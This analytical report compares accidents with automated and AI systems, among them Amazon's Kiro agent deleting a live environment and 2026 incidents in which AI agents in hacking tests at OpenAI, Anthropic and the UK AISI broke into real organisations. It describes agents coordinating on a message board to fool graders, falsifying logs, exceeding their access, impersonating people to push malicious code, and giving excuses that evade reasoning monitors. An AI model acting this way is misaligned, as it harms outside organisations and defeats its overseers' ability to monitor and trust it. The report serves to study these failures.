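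Amazon published a rebuttal the next day. The company said the December interruption affected only Cost Explorer, which helps customers track their spending, in one of its 39 regions. It also said no customer had contacted it about the interruption. Amazon attributed the problem to a misconfigured role that gave the engineer broader permissions than intended, and said any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. It had also told the newspaper that Kiro asks for authorization by default and that the company had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools.

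Amazon's description of the scale is convincing. The interruption was much smaller than the October outage, and nobody has claimed that it spread to other services. Amazon's rebuttal is weaker on the agent's role, because the company denies that AI was the cause but doesn't deny that Kiro chose to delete the environment.

Its statements about the other incident are harder to follow. Amazon first told the newspaper that "both instances" were user error and that the second hadn't affected a "customer facing AWS service". In the rebuttal, it called the claim that a second event "impacted AWS" entirely false. Both statements could be true if the second incident affected only an internal system, but readers of the rebuttal could easily conclude there was no second incident.

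### The retail outages of March 2026

Three weeks later, Amazon's shopping site had four serious incidents in one week, according to *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, *Fortune*, 2026). In the worst, shoppers couldn't check out, see prices or reach their accounts for about six hours. More than 22,000 users reported problems (*Fortune*, 2026), and Amazon attributed the outage to "a software code deployment".

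A briefing note for a meeting about the site's reliability described a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius", meaning each had widespread effects. The note listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors, according to the Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*. It also mentioned new uses of generative AI for which safeguards were "not yet fully established". Someone removed the reference to AI-assisted changes before the meeting, Roytburg writes, citing the Financial Times, which had seen both versions.

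In a second rebuttal, Amazon says that only one of the recent incidents involved an AI tool and that none involved code written by AI. In that incident, it says, an engineer followed bad advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon adds that its systems let the engineer's mistake affect more than it should have. A critic at Last Week in AWS, a newsletter about Amazon's cloud, was unimpressed by the distinction between writing bad code and giving bad advice.

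The deletion doesn't show which version of the note was right, although it looks suspicious. An editor might remove a statement because it was true but embarrassing, or because it was false. The original note also described a pattern going back to the third quarter of 2025, while Amazon's rebuttal is about outages in a single week. AI tools could therefore have contributed to several of the earlier incidents and only one of that week's.

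After the December interruption, AWS introduced staff training and mandatory peer review for access to live systems. In the retail business, the Financial Times reported, junior and mid-level engineers needed a senior engineer to approve AI-assisted changes. Amazon denies introducing new approval requirements and says it updated its internal guidance. According to CNBC, whose reporting Roytburg cites, the executive in charge also promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the site.

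The retail case is a reason not to rely on a person to check an agent's work. In December the agent acted without anyone reviewing its decision, but in the March incident the AI tool's mistake went through a person and still reached the website.

### User error or agent failure?

The December interruption seems to have required both the engineer's broad permissions and Kiro's decision to delete, so either narrower permissions or better judgment by the agent would have prevented it. "User error" and "agent failure" can therefore both be accurate descriptions, and they differ mainly in which fix they suggest.

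Amazon's explanation has a practical advantage, because a company can tighten permissions within hours but can't be sure that the next model will have better judgment. Peer review also protects against careless people and faulty scripts.

The comparison with "any developer tool" is weaker. A conventional script deletes an environment because somebody wrote an instruction to delete it, perhaps by mistake. An agent can choose to delete it to reach some other goal, even if the person who set that goal never considered deletion. Gizmodo grants that a person could have made the same error but points out that an AI agent made this one.

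Agents may cause more accidents than people even if they make no more mistakes per change, because they make more changes. Suppose one change in 10,000 badly damages a live system, whether a person or an agent makes it. A team that makes 100 changes a week will have such an accident about once every two years. If agents raise that to 2,000 changes a week, the team will have one about every five weeks. Amazon said it had seen no evidence of more frequent mistakes, but that doesn't rule out an increase in accidents, because it gave no figures for mistakes per change or over time.

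In the December case, Amazon made the agent, employed the engineer and controlled the permissions, so the company is responsible even if the cause was "user error". If the agent deleted a paying Kiro customer's system, the same explanation could shift responsibility to the customer, who sets permissions for its own engineers and would bear the loss. Amazon has a commercial reason to prefer the user-error explanation, and employees who dislike the tools or fear for their jobs may have a reason to blame the agent.

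The NTSB faulted both the operator and the company for Uber's crash in Tempe, and fault can be shared in the same way here. The interruption is relevant to competitive deployment under either explanation, because Amazon itself says a check was missing.

### How much pressure was there to use the tools?

Amazon employees told the Financial Times that the company had set a target for 80% of its developers to use AI for coding at least once a week and was tracking their progress. Gizmodo adds that the company reportedly steered staff towards Kiro and away from rival tools such as OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, which some engineers preferred. Amazon sells Kiro by subscription, so heavy use by its own developers would help it improve and promote the product. The company said it wanted customers and employees to benefit from greater efficiency.

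This is fairly good evidence of pressure to adopt AI, but poor evidence that the pressure caused an outage. A developer could meet the weekly target by asking for help with a few lines of code, without giving an agent access to a live system. No published memo or testimony shows that anyone skipped a review to meet the target or to get ahead of a rival. The evidence of commercial pressure at Boeing was much more direct.

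Job cuts are another possible cause. Amazon announced about 30,000 corporate layoffs between October 2025 and January 2026. Several engineers told the Financial Times that, because of the cuts, their units were dealing with more urgent incidents each day. Amazon disputes this. Fewer staff might also mean less time to review what an agent proposes, so the two explanations could overlap.

Amazon continued to build and use agents after the incidents. In August 2026 it announced Kiro Crew, which lets several agents keep working on jobs such as investigating incidents "without active supervision", according to InfoQ's *AWS Open Sources Kiro Crew for Asynchronous Coding Agents* (2026). In November the Amazon engineer Goldberg (2026) described in *How we built the agents that built AWS Emulator* how thousands of autonomous agents wrote every line of a new product, an imitation of AWS. A mistake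 in this product is less dangerous than one in AWS itself because developers run it on their own computers.

### Agents that repair outages

One of Kiro's teams now uses an agent to investigate alarms, under tighter limits than the engineers set in December. *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes an alarm that went off at 2:33 a.m. on a Sunday. Less than 14 minutes later, the agent had produced a diagnosis with evidence and a recommended next step, and the engineer on duty decided what to do. Almost 97% of the agent's actions only read information, and the team can require approval for the rest.

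This arrangement could shorten detection lag without giving the agent power to delete anything. But it depends on the engineer actually weighing the diagnosis, and an agent that is nearly always right could cause the same complacency that Uber's test cars did.

Some engineers want to go further. Boris Tane, who has founded a company on the idea, proposes that agents should fix what they can and call a person only for a problem they can't solve. In *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming* (2026), Hochstein, who writes about software failures, expects some companies to try this and expects it to work in many cases. The danger he foresees is an agent that doesn't recognize its limits:

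1. A complicated fault occurs that the agent can't handle.
2. The agent tries to repair it anyway and makes it worse.
3. People join late and have to understand both the original fault and everything the agent has done since.
4. The agent may still be making changes while they work.

Hochstein argues that better models won't necessarily remove this danger, because a more capable agent may also be harder to predict. This is a forecast, but AWS's engineers faced a simpler version of the problem in October 2025. The automatic response that removed working load balancers was meant to protect customers, and the engineers had to turn it off before connections recovered. They could do so because they knew what it did and where to disable it. An agent that improvises its repairs would be harder to follow, though it might also have noticed that the health checks were wrong.

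### Electricity grids

A power grid has less room for error than a website because supply and demand have to match from second to second. Engineers can't undo a surge in demand afterwards the way exchanges cancelled trades after the Flash Crash.

*Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* examines a hypothetical "smart grid" in which AI agents trade electricity and help manage its use. It identifies four patterns that could arise even if no single agent was faulty. Two of them, herding and collusion without an agreement, are also dangers in financial markets. Agents might also develop their own ways of communicating, and different kinds of agents might interact in ways that make the market chaotic. This last pattern is a problem for the idea that variety makes a fleet of agents safer, because variety is part of the cause.

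Herding in the market could become a physical problem. Suppose 500,000 households each have an agent that charges the car when electricity is cheapest, and each car charges for an hour at 7 kilowatts. If the price drops at midnight and every agent responds at once, demand jumps by 3.5 gigawatts, comparable to the output of several large power stations. If the agents spread their charging evenly over six hours, the extra demand is only about 0.6 gigawatts. The grid operator could spread the charging by giving households different start times, for much the same reason that CrowdStrike now releases its rules in stages.

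The study uses constructed scenarios, so it can show how such failures might happen but not how likely they are. Gartner (2026), a consultancy, goes further and predicts that misconfigured AI will shut down critical infrastructure in a G20 country by 2028. That prediction concerns misconfiguration rather than interacting agents, so it is closer to Amazon's account of the December interruption than to the smart-grid scenarios.

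No public investigation appears to have traced a grid failure to an AI agent, let alone to several agents interacting. This is limited reassurance, because investigators would need detailed records of what each program did, and an agent's part in a failure could be hard to separate from that of older automation. In the San Francisco blackout, the failure started in the grid, with a substation fire, and spread to Waymo's self-driving cars.

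## Security incidents: AI agents that broke into real systems during tests

AI agents attacked real organisations in 2026, although no public investigation has tied a power failure to an AI agent. The attacks happened while OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates AI models, were testing how well the agents could hack. The testers had switched off some of the safeguards that customers' versions carry, to measure everything the models could do.

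### How the OpenAI incident unfolded

OpenAI was running a test called ExploitGym, which measures whether an agent can exploit a flaw in a piece of software. Most of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and didn't intend to release. In July 2026, agents in this test reached the internet and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI gives this sequence in its technical report on the incident:

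| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| May | In training runs, left notes for one another on a shared internal service and sometimes reached the internet | A team noticed some of this around 26 May |
| 26–27 June | Took control of the service and probed the internal network | Received an alert on 27 June, traced it to the test and let the run continue |
| 4–6 July | Used the service so heavily that it went down late on 4 July | Found the takeover on 5 July, then rebuilt the service and closed the weaknesses it knew about |
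| 7–8 July | Reached the internet again and started a new message board | Restarted the tests on 7 July |
| 11–13 July | Entered Hugging Face's systems | Didn't notice |
| 19 July | Attacked OpenAI's own infrastructure | Received another alert and began stopping the tests |
| 20–21 July | | Told Hugging Face on the 20th and the public on the 21st |

The agents ran code on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI found no effect on its own customers' data.

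Hugging Face noticed the break-in before OpenAI did. On 16 July it disclosed an attack by "an autonomous AI agent" and said it had told law enforcement, but didn't know whose agent it was, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer worried about its own data.

OpenAI's systems raised an alert on 19 July, about eight days after the Hugging Face intrusion began, but the alert was about the separate attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure. Staff linked the agents to the Hugging Face intrusion on 20 July, when they found stolen Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. They might have taken longer if the agents had stopped after Hugging Face, although Hugging Face's investigators had already found the name of an OpenAI server.

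### Why the warnings didn't stop the test

OpenAI doesn't describe any action taken after the May observations. In early July, the leaders responsible for incident response still didn't know about the message board or understand why it mattered. This is an example of what Barkett and colleagues call structural secrecy.

The missed warning in May also made the agents more dangerous. According to OpenAI, the agents that started the new message board in July ran on a model that had trained while the old board and the internet access were available. OpenAI later reviewed the training records and found that cheating and out-of-bounds probing had become more common as training went on, because they sometimes earned the model a reward. A flaw in a training environment can teach a model to look for more flaws, whereas Boeing's aircraft did not become more dangerous after employees raised doubts about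 MCAS.

On 27 June, the staff who answered the alert correctly concluded that agents in the hacking test were using the internal service as a message board and as a route to other parts of the network. They advised that there was no need to stop the run. OpenAI doesn't give their reasons. A hacking test is supposed to produce traffic that looks like an attack, so finding the source may have reassured them. OpenAI also had no clear rule for when an agent's misbehaviour should end a test, and it has since begun to write one.

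The outage was a stronger warning, because on 5 July staff found that someone had taken over the service at administrator level. They took it offline, repaired it and reported the flaw to its developer, but they treated the problem as a weakness in one piece of software. The agents still tended to search for weaknesses, and within about a day of the restart they had used a different flaw that nobody knew about. The SEC had criticized Knight Capital for much the same mistake, fixing one system after its 2011 loss without checking the others.

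OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, it could have responded sooner to some of the early signals. It also says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This monitoring uses an AI system to read a model's "chain of thought", the reasoning it writes down as it works. Before the incident, OpenAI had used it mainly on agents that wrote code for its staff, and much less on research tests.

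Nobody outside OpenAI has confirmed this account of its decisions. OpenAI commissioned an independent review, but Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that it asked the reviewers to look only at events from 7 to 13 July. The formal review period began on 26 June, but nearly all the data came from 7 July or later. The review also excluded OpenAI's safeguards and its response. By contrast, a congressional committee could read Boeing's emails after the 737 MAX crashes.

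### Seven hundred agents

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what reviewers from METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, learned in six days at OpenAI's offices. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI could redact the text, but the reviewers say they noted any omission important to their conclusions. They had about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents and more than 70,000 messages and files, which was too much to read in six days, so they relied heavily on AI agents that they call "often-unreliable".

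The new message board began on 8 July with an agent that had an impossible task. More than 50 agents joined within a few hours, and about 1,200 had joined by 13 July. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face, until Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July. When the attack started, 533 active agents had been on the board for at least four hours, and over 90% of them quickly joined in.

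In their written reasoning, agents recognized that the attack was outside their task and unethical. They joined because they expected it to help the group cheat and were generally inclined to help their "peers". This resembles the deference in Nagaraj and Lee's theory, in which agents copy one another's mistakes. It is also some of the best evidence that agents built on the same model can fail together, though it comes from a test rather than deployed systems.

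Sharing a model was not enough to make agents use the board, however. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in these experiments, so most never used it. The difficulty of the task mattered a great deal. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board, so each was about 47 times as likely to come up as one of the other 700. Agents that worked for longer were also more likely to use the board.

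The two reports differ on what the agents were after. OpenAI says they were looking for solutions to their tasks online. Wijk and colleagues think their main aim was to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. According to Greenblatt (2026), a short summary with the same title, the agents had found a way within four hours to produce the secret text that counts as proof of success. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would also check how they got the text. They attacked another company to get around this check, but OpenAI hadn't switched on any such check, and the agents could have passed by submitting their false answers.

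Agents also tried to falsify the record of what they had done. Wijk and colleagues found false outputs in about 7% of the transcripts, all of them small and obvious trials. The reviewers found that the agents were nearly always trying to deceive the scorer and only rarely people. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see, which is hard to reconcile with the 7% finding unless the two refer to different logs. Investigators of future accidents will depend on such records, as the NTSB depended on the data from Uber's car, which could not edit it.

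### Anthropic's three incidents

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to look for similar cases in its own tests. Anthropic began its review on 23 July, stopped all its cybersecurity tests that day and had found three incidents by 24 July. Its report, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, covers 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. Claude gained unauthorized access to real organisations' systems in six of those runs, four of which involved the same organisation and count as one incident.

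All six were "capture the flag" exercises, in which the model has to break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve a piece of secret text. Irregular, a contractor, built the exercises. Anthropic told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but the machines were connected to the internet. Anthropic attributes this to a misunderstanding with Irregular and says neither company knew about the connection. Anthropic also didn't tell Claude which systems were off limits.

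For most of each run, Claude treated the real systems it found as part of the exercise. This was not an absurd mistake, because such exercises often include realistic details. The three models behaved differently as evidence to the contrary built up:

| Model | What it did | How it responded to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Attacked a company that had the same name as the fictional target and reached several hundred rows of live data | Recognized that the company was real and carried on |
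| Claude Mythos 5 (one run) | Published malicious software that 15 real systems installed, then entered a security company's systems | Noted that this would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, then talked itself back into believing in a simulation |
| An internal research model (one run) | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Concluded that the target was real and stopped |

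Mythos 5 took the machines' 2026 date as proof that the environment was staged. In two of its four runs, Opus 4.7 reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise.

Anthropic contacted the three organisations on 27 July. The two it reached hadn't noticed anything. The earliest incident dated from April, so it had gone undetected for about three months.

Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, but most of the runs probably never put Claude in such a situation, so the low rate doesn't show that it nearly always behaves well in one. When Anthropic later built a simulated exercise with no legitimate solution, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time.

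### Anthropic revises its explanation

In July, Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure" than to a failure of alignment, the effort to make a model act as its developers intend. The harness is the software that connects a model to its tools. Anthropic pointed out that OpenAI's models had broken out of isolation, whereas Claude had used a connection that somebody had left open.

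Six weeks later, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a fourth incident, which the first search had missed, bringing the total to seven runs. The incident happened in January 2026 with an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, and Anthropic found it in August. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

The company now thinks that the models showed two forms of misalignment. It calls one "biased reasoning", meaning that a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies carrying on. The other is "recklessness", a tendency to keep pursuing a task even when this could do harm. Anthropic says it shouldn't have drawn strong conclusions about what Claude believed from what Claude wrote. The evidence against Mythos 5 is the most detailed:

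- Anthropic restarted the model from points partway through its run and edited the evidence in front of it. Making it clearer that the environment was real led the model to acknowledge possible harm more often, but didn't meaningfully change what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.
- Fresh copies of Mythos 5 saw individual results from the run without the history. They were much more likely to recognize that the system was real.
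- The model was more willing to admit possible harm when Anthropic told it that no outside observer would see the answer.

Measurements of the model's internal activity also suggested that its statements sometimes didn't match its internal state, but Anthropic calls this evidence weak.

The results were different for the other models. Opus 4.7 became much less likely to continue when Anthropic added clues that the attack was unauthorized, so better instructions might have prevented its incident. The internal research model's decision to stop had been the most encouraging result in July, but the model continued its attack in most of the reruns. Anthropic now thinks the model's earlier restraint may have been luck.

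These experiments also weaken the case for relying on a model's written reasoning to catch misbehaviour. Anthropic found that its new monitors that read this reasoning would not have flagged Mythos 5's run, because they treated its claim to be in a simulation as true. Monitors that can block actions as they happen caught such behaviour reliably. OpenAI says its own monitoring would have raised an alert in time. That may well be true, since its agents wrote openly about cheating, but the next model might write a more convincing excuse.

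### The UK trials

Four days after OpenAI's disclosure, agents in AISI's tests began to act against real people. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge with seven models. AISI counted 19 unauthorized actions by agents on the internet, across 10 of the runs.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unauthorized actions | Unauthorized actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
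| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It posed as several invented people to press the project's volunteer maintainer to accept the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier posts to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no evidence of real harm. AISI says that several cases came close to causing harm, and that preventing it depended on people being careful.

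One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used what it left behind. AISI's agents were not involved in OpenAI's message board, so similar cooperation arose in two separate organisations.

AISI had deliberately given these agents internet access, partly so that they could download tools, so none of them escaped containment. It hadn't told them not to use that access against outsiders. AISI had considered this an acceptable risk with earlier models and says it didn't revisit the decision quickly enough as models improved, which looks like a mild case of normalization of deviance. In some runs, faulty instructions also led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. But agents misbehaved even in runs where they had what they needed to solve the challenge properly.

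AISI noticed the incident on 28 July, when its general security monitoring detected unusual data leaving one of its systems. It had no monitoring designed for the test itself. It shut down every run within an hour of the alert. OpenAI's staff also acted on the day of their final alert, but they had not acted on an earlier one.

### Operational error or misaligned behaviour?

People who blame operations argue that secure tests would have prevented most of the harm. Anthropic still believes that none of its four incidents would have happened if the contractor's machines had been offline as intended. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes the incidents as a problem in the supply chain for tests "rather than four independent model failures", because the same contractor built the tests in all four. Four different models ran into trouble because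 they all depended on one supplier's setup, which is a common-mode weakness in the terms used for CrowdStrike.

The opposing argument is based on what the agents did once they had access. OpenAI itself calls the incident "misaligned behavior in an outlier scenario", in which impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from other agents coincided. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents knew the attack was out of scope, so a false belief that they were in a simulation can't excuse them. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers don't expect better security alone to prevent a repeat as agents become more capable. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the three reviewers calls the attack "a major warning shot".

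AISI's trials allow a rough comparison, because AISI deliberately gave every agent the same internet access. In 112 of the 122 runs, the agent took no unauthorized action, so access alone doesn't explain the behaviour. Mythos 5 misbehaved in about 21% of its runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in about 3%. The choice of model therefore seems to matter, although GPT-5.6 Sol's rate reflects only one run with an unauthorized action.

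Both explanations hold for most of these incidents, as they did when Amazon's Kiro deleted a live system. An operational error gave the agents an opportunity, and their own tendencies determined how they used it. The evidence for misalignment is strongest for OpenAI's agents and for Mythos 5, and weakest for Opus 4.7, which responded to clues about authorization. Anthropic has also moved from its July account towards misalignment, the explanation that is worse for its product. This is some evidence for misalignment, because the company had a reputational reason to leave the July account unchanged.

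The independent evidence covers only part of the dispute. Wijk and colleagues examined how OpenAI's agents reasoned and cooperated, but not how training produced that behaviour. METR has signed an agreement to investigate Anthropic's four incidents, initially for eight weeks, with access to transcripts and staff. AISI also planned a review by METR.

The two explanations call for different fixes. Closing an internet connection is quick, but some tests and most useful agents need one. Training models to behave better is slower and harder to verify. In Anthropic's simulated exercises, the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions about 30% of the time, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5. Part of that improvement may not be real. Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models behave better because of their training or because they can tell they are being tested, according to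 XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

### Was competition a cause?

None of the reports by OpenAI, Anthropic, AISI, or Wijk and colleagues names competitive pressure as a cause. OpenAI's restart on 7 July is the most suspicious decision, because it came only two days after staff discovered that agents had taken over an internal service. OpenAI doesn't explain why it restarted so soon. The reason might have been a deadline for a new model or confidence in the repair. Wijk and colleagues couldn't have determined the reason, because OpenAI's response was outside their remit.

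Some evidence suggests that competition was not the main cause. AISI has no products or competitors, yet it made similar mistakes. Anthropic's first incident happened in January 2026, and the company didn't withdraw its promise to pause until February, so the withdrawal can't have caused that incident. Competition could still have contributed indirectly. If it makes models improve faster, testers have less time to notice when an old precaution stops working, and AISI says its own error was missing such a change. The link to competition is an inference, and the same reasoning would apply to anything that speeds up progress.

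In these incidents, the tests themselves caused the accidents. This also differs from the usual picture of competitive deployment, in which a company skips a test to release a product sooner, and from the two-firm game, in which testing lowers the chance of an accident and its only drawback is delay. A company that tests more thoroughly, with fewer safeguards and more realistic targets, learns more about its model but may expose outsiders to more danger. This is another hazard externality, because Hugging Face and the owners of the 15 systems that installed Mythos 5's software had no say in the tests.

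### What the testers changed

OpenAI stopped all work with the research model on 25 July. It has since restricted network access across its research systems and extended its monitoring to training and tests. On 27 June the test continued because staff saw no need to stop it. Under the new procedure, staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. Knight Capital lacked a rule like this in 2012. OpenAI is also building tools to stop tests automatically if nobody answers an alert.

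Anthropic now sets security requirements for contractors that test its unreleased models without the usual safeguards. Its pre-release tests now include a misconfigured exercise with no permitted solution, because earlier tests did not show that Mythos 5 would behave so badly. AISI used to give agents internet access by default and now requires a reason. It is introducing monitoring that can block an agent during a test, and will check that each task has a permitted solution.

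All three organisations therefore fixed the immediate fault and changed the way they work, which is more than Knight did after its first loss. They did so publicly and before any regulator forced them to, though the European Commission may yet open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Without OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July, Anthropic might not have searched its records, and the organisations that Claude had broken into might still not know.

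## What the cases share and where they differ

The evidence that competition caused these accidents is much stronger for some than for others. The table compares fifteen cases. In its second column, "documented" means records tie rivalry to a safety decision, "partly" means records show competitive pressure but its effect on the accident is unclear, and "inferred" means the link is only an outsider's guess.

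| Accident | Competition as a cause | Earlier warnings | How it spread | Detection lag | Who bore the harm | What people corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-16, 1960 | Partly | Fuel leak, burst seals | Switch to engine to fuel tank | No time to react | People at the launch pad | Little; launches soon resumed |
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | None found | Three of four faults had happened before | Valve to reactor core | Most of 2 h 22 min | Mainly the plant | Training, instruments, inspectors |
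| Patriot, 2003 | None found | Poor identification in exercises | Wrong label to missile launch | Moments to react | Three allied aircrew | Advisers urged more operator control |
| Flash Crash, 2010 | Inferred | Shrinking buy orders | Futures to shares | 13 min to the first pause | Investors | Trading pauses, order controls |
| Knight Capital, 2012 | Inferred | 97 emails, a 2011 loss | One server to 154 companies' shares | Almost none, but 45 min to stop | Mostly Knight | Regulator fined Knight |
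| Uber, 2018 | Partly | Manager's email, phone use | Stayed in one car | 4.4 seconds | A pedestrian | Braking, staffing, supervision |
| 737 MAX, 2018–19 | Documented | Simulator result, employees' questions | Sensor to tail, in a shared design | 135 days from first crash to US grounding | 346 people killed; Boeing's finances | Software, pilot training |
| Cruise, 2023 | Inferred | None known | Stayed in one car | 22 days to suspension | A pedestrian | Recall of 950 cars |
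| CrowdStrike, 2024 | None found | None known | One file to 8.5 million computers | Flaw hidden for five months | Customers | Input check, staged releases |
| AWS outage, 2025 | None found | Outages in 2015 and 2021 | Database to servers to load balancers | Under 50 min | Customers and their users | Faulty automation off, limits on queues |
| Waymo blackout, 2025 | None found | None known | Grid to traffic signals to remote staff | Unpublished | Passengers, other road users | Outage data for cars |
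| Amazon's AI tools, 2025–26 | Partly | Earlier disruption (disputed) | One service; later the shopping site | Unpublished | Amazon and its customers | Peer review for live systems |
| OpenAI's tests, 2026 | Inferred | Alerts, a takeover of an internal service | Message board to 700 agents to Hugging Face | About nine days | Hugging Face | Network limits, monitoring, a rule for stopping |
| Anthropic's tests, 2026 | None found | None known | One contractor's setup, used repeatedly | Up to seven months | Outside organisations | Contractor rules, a new pre-release test |
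| AISI's trials, 2026 | None (no competitors) | An outdated precaution | Messages left for later agents | About three days | A volunteer's project, without known damage | Internet access only with a reason |

### How strong is the evidence of competition?

The 737 MAX is the only case with a complete documentary record linking a rival's product to a safety decision. Anthropic documented a competitive motive when it withdrew its promise to pause, but that case involved no accident.

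The entries in the column depend partly on who investigated. A congressional committee obtained Boeing's emails, whereas AWS, CrowdStrike, Waymo and OpenAI wrote the main accounts of their own failures. "None found" is therefore weak evidence that competition played no part. But outside investigators didn't always find that competition played a part either. The NTSB didn't include it in its findings on Uber, and the SEC didn't blame it for Knight's losses.

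### Warnings, safeguards and permissions

In most of the rows, people had seen, or could have seen, a warning before the harm. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, find the same in older disasters and partly blame organisations that don't want bad news. Silicon Valley Bank's risk staff ran a stress test that showed rising interest rates would hurt the bank's bonds, and responded by changing assumptions in the risk model. About two and a half years later, losses on bonds set off the run that destroyed the bank.

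Hindsight makes warnings look clearer than they were. Suppose one internal warning in 500 precedes an accident. Investigators who start from the accident will always find a warning, but staff who stopped work for every warning would stop needlessly 499 times out of 500. Stopping may still be worthwhile if it causes little disruption, and pausing an AI test for half an hour disrupts far less than grounding a fleet of airliners.

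The safeguards in these cases also relied on one another. Boeing counted on pilots to handle a faulty MCAS but didn't tell them it existed. Uber's software left emergencies to an operator who had come to trust it. Two independent safeguards that each miss one fault in ten will both miss only one in a hundred, but if the second always fails when the first does, they still miss one in ten.

Third, several systems could do more than their task required. Kiro could delete a live environment, and AISI's agents had internet access by default. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* proposes matching the monitoring to the stakes of an agent's actions, how easily people can reverse them, and what the agent's design lets it do. By this standard, an agent that deletes records or moves money needs a check before it does so, because an alarm afterward can't undo the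 action.

The cases differ in how long the problem took to detect. Crashes and outages are obvious right away, but the break-ins during Anthropic's tests went unnoticed for months because nothing stopped working. Faster shutdown would have helped Knight, but it couldn't have helped Anthropic until someone checked the tests.

### Why a team of agents can be less safe than one

Warnings also go unheeded in teams made up entirely of AI agents, as Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, found when they compared single agents with teams running on the same model. In their two programming tasks, a manager agent divided the work among eight coders. Every task set a safety goal against a business goal, and the agents couldn't meet both:

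- **Sepsis.** The agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It had to catch 95% of cases at an average cost of at most $1,000 a patient. Catching that many would have cost at least $1,445.
- **News.** The agents built a program to recommend 50 articles that would draw many views but include at most 5% misinformation. Only 45 of the 90 test articles were genuine, so even a perfect filter would have missed the safety goal.
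- **Consulting.** Teams of eleven or twelve wrote proposals for ten clients, some with harmless requests and others wanting help with things like evading sanctions. Another AI model graded the ethics of each proposal.

On the sepsis task, the team running on Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, caught 59 percentage points fewer cases than the single agent, missing about 16 more of the 28 sepsis patients. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only 5 and 1 for two less capable models. On the news task, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, 3 points, compared with 12 to 17 for the others. The consulting gap was clear for Opus 4.1 and smaller for most other models. A developer therefore can't predict how a team will behave by testing one agent, or by testing the team on a different task.

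Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Coders kept to their own modules, and teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished program, notice that it missed patients, or fix it when they did. Across all five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams on average, but only 4 points higher after adjusting for these three behaviours.

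That result may be somewhat biased because the AI model that labelled the behaviours had access to each run's outcome, although it was instructed to quote evidence and not to reason backwards from the outcome. On the news task, the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model.

Most of the obvious remedies didn't work reliably, including a group chat, reviews of one another's code, and telling every coder that it was personally responsible for safety. In the best remedy, the manager wrote a safety specification for the whole system and one coder became safety lead, with authority to change any file. This brought teams on the sepsis task back to the single agent's level, but on the news task it left Opus 4.6 with a gap of 8 points.

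The study covers only Claude models and treats the single agent's choice as correct. A hospital with a limited budget might reasonably accept more missed patients to save money, though probably not this many.

### Agents that serve different people

Those teams at least shared a goal. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, gave each user a separate agent and had the agents share a limited resource. They compared this arrangement with one coordinator agent serving everybody, using five models and 77 scenarios. These are the results for Claude Opus 5 when the agents could send messages:

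| Shared resource | Measure | Separate agents | One coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget for AI computing | Value of finished work, as a share of the best possible | 30% | 64% |
| Queue for merging code | Value of merged changes, as a share of the best feasible plan | 81% | 92% |
| Clinic calendar, with facts spread over several calls | Urgent patient seen in time and displaced patient rebooked | 70% | 85% |

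In the fourth setting, a group order or booking, the coordinator honoured a particular user's request about twice as often as the separate agents did.

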